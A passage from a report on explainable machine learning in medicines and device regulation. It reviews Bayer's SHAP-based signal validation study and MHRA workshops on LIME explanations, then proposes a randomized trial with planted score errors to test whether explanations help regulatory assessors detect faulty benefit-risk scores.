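Neither the European workshops nor the South African study involved machine learning. The drug company Bayer has tested a model with SHAP explanations on its own safety experts, whose work resembles that of the FDA's safety reviewers. Each month, Bayer's software flags side effects that people report unusually often for a particular drug. The experts then decide whether each one is a signal, meaning a possible new risk that needs investigation, or belongs to one of five "no signal" categories, such as side effects that the company already lists for the drug.

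Imran, Bhatti and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised Machine Learning-Based Decision Support for Signal Validation Classification*, trained a model to predict the experts' choice. From February to April 2021, the experts saw each prediction with a confidence score and the three inputs that SHAP ranked highest, then made their own decision. The model matched them in 86% of cases in the first month and 83% in each of the next two. These figures look less impressive when broken down:

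| Flagged side effects | Number | Model matched the expert |
|---|---|---|
| All | 133 | 84% |
| Flagged before for the same drug | 90 | 90% |
| Flagged for the first time | 43 | 72% |
| "No signal: medical judgement" | 94 | 93% |
| All other categories | 39 | 64% |

A model that always answered "no signal: medical judgement" would have matched the experts 71% of the time. The model agreed with experts more often on repeat cases partly because its inputs included how experts had classified the same side effect before. The most serious gap is that none of the 133 cases turned out to be a signal, so the experiment couldn't show whether explanations help experts notice when the model misses a real danger. An earlier test on past data included one signal, which the model missed.

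The experts might also have agreed with the model partly because they saw its answer first. Imran and colleagues say the predictions worked like an independent second opinion and didn't bias the experts. The earlier test gives this some support, because the model matched 83 to 84% of decisions that experts had made without seeing its predictions. If the predictions had strongly influenced the experts in 2021, agreement should have risen.

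The researchers also credit SHAP with winning the experts' acceptance. The experts had asked for a way to understand the predictions, and they said in a final survey that they would like to use the model. But every expert received the SHAP results, so we can't know whether they would have accepted the predictions and confidence scores without them.

The experts could learn very little from the explanations. In one example, the model predicted "no signal: medical judgement" with 97% confidence. The three inputs were the number of new cases for the drug, the fact that the software had flagged this side effect for the first time, and the percentage of patients who had not recovered. The display didn't show the direction of any input's effect, so an expert couldn't tell whether a high percentage of unrecovered patients had counted for or against dismissing the case. The experts accepted the model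 with these explanations, but they may not have understood it.

### What device regulators and clinicians wanted

Regulators may not be very interested in explanations of single cases. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that the MHRA held with regulators, clinicians and data scientists. The workshops were about medical devices, not medicines, and the group looked at three models that predicted heart attacks from synthetic patient records.

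The regulators preferred simpler models when these performed about as well as complex ones. Here the neural network had the lowest AUROC of the three models (0.80, against 0.90 for logistic regression), so choosing a simpler model did not mean worse performance. The regulators valued rankings of the inputs that mattered most to each model overall. These rankings differed between models, which they took as a reason to examine several models before choosing one. They showed little interest in explanations of a model's answer for a single patient, as long as clinicians could use such explanations safely.

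The clinicians wanted explanations of individual cases but found the LIME charts slow to read, although the data scientists had thought them simple. Like the regulators, a medicines assessor needs to know whether a model is sound in general, but must also reach a decision about one case, as the clinicians do.

The researchers then ran an experiment with eight other clinicians and ten synthetic patients. The neural network was wrong about two of the patients. For each patient, the clinicians made their own diagnosis, then saw the network's answer, its confidence and a LIME explanation. All eight said the explanations had made them more confident in their diagnoses.

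The clinicians' majority view differed from the network's answer for six patients, and they switched to the network's answer for five of them. Their overall accuracy improved, because the network was right about four of the six. But at least one switch was a mistake. The clinicians had correctly judged a patient to be at high risk of a heart attack, then changed their minds when the network predicted a low risk. The regulators saw this as a sign of over-reliance.

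Deciding before they saw the network's answer didn't fully protect the clinicians. Confidence figures might not have helped either, because in the workshops the network's confidence had been 97% for both a correct prediction and a false alarm. The experiment can't show what the explanations contributed, because the clinicians always saw them together with the answer. It also produced only 16 judgements of cases the network got wrong.

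### A trial that could settle the question

None of these studies compared assessors who saw a benefit-risk score with an explanation to assessors who saw the score alone. None of the 82 health studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed did either. A group of regulators could run such a trial with files they already have, including applications they refused.

The trial would randomly assign assessors to three groups. All would read the same trial results and see the same scores, calculated with the additive formula. The first group would see only the score. The second would also get an attribution chart comparing the drug with its comparator, and the third would get the full table of weights, values and scales. Using one formula would ensure that any difference between the groups came from what they saw with the score, not from the quality of the model.

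The organisers would plant errors in some of the scores. These should be clear mistakes, not debatable weights. In the running example, three possible errors would look like this:

| Planted error | Score | Attributions (efficacy, serious harm, tolerability) | Table entry for serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | +0.15, −0.09, −0.02 | Weight 0.3, value 0.40, scale 0–10% |
| Harm rate of 6% misread as 3% | 0.73 | +0.15, 0, −0.02 | Weight 0.3, value 0.70, scale 0–10% |
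| Harm scale widened to 50%, weight unchanged | 0.78 | +0.15, −0.02, −0.02 | Weight 0.3, value 0.88, scale 0–50% |
| Serious harm left out, other weights rescaled | 0.74 | +0.21, no bar, −0.03 | No entry |

An assessor who knew that the new drug harmed twice as many patients as the comparator could notice the first error in the chart, because the bar for serious harm would show no penalty. The second error would be harder to identify there, since a small penalty might just mean that the analyst gave harm little weight. An assessor could find the cause in the table, but only by looking at the scale.

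Each assessor might judge 12 applications, 4 of them with a planted error. Every application would have a sound and a faulty version, and assessors would be randomly assigned one or the other. This would prevent the problem in the sleep study by Kraft and colleagues, which used a different recording for each condition.

The main result would be the share of faulty scores that assessors refused to rely on. The organisers would also have to count how many sound scores the assessors refused, or a group that distrusted every score would appear to do best. The organisers should record whether assessors could name the error, how long they took and, last of all, how much they said they trusted the score.

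As in the earlier estimate, suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20% in the share of errors caught. Each group then needs this many judgements of faulty scores:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² / (0.4 − 0.2)² ≈ 82

Here 0.3 is the average of the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% would take slightly more judgements, about 97 per group.

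The formula assumes that every judgement is independent, but a careful assessor will tend to catch several errors and a careless one few. To allow for this, the organisers would multiply *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of faulty scores each assessor judges and *r* is how strongly one assessor's judgements are correlated. With four faulty scores each, the 82 judgements become:

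| Correlation *r* | Judgements per group | Assessors per group | Assessors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 107 | 27 | 81 |
| 0.3 | 156 | 39 | 117 |

These numbers are for one comparison between two groups, so the organisers should name the main comparison in advance or recruit more people. Even 81 assessors is far more than took part in the South African study or completed the EMA's questionnaires, so several agencies would have to cooperate. If each application took half a day, the assessors would spend about 490 working days in total. Regulators could reduce this by giving them short extracts, but errors might then be easier to find than in a full application.

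Assessors who know they are in a trial may also be more watchful than usual. That would raise the share of errors caught in all three groups, so the differences between groups would be more informative than each group's share.

The design favours attributions because they completely describe a model that is a simple sum. The organisers could also give a fourth group the learned model's scores and SHAP chart, then ask how much the new drug's score would rise if it matched the comparator on tolerability. Assessors who answered 0.07, the figure on the chart, instead of 0.12 would have taken the chart as a prediction.
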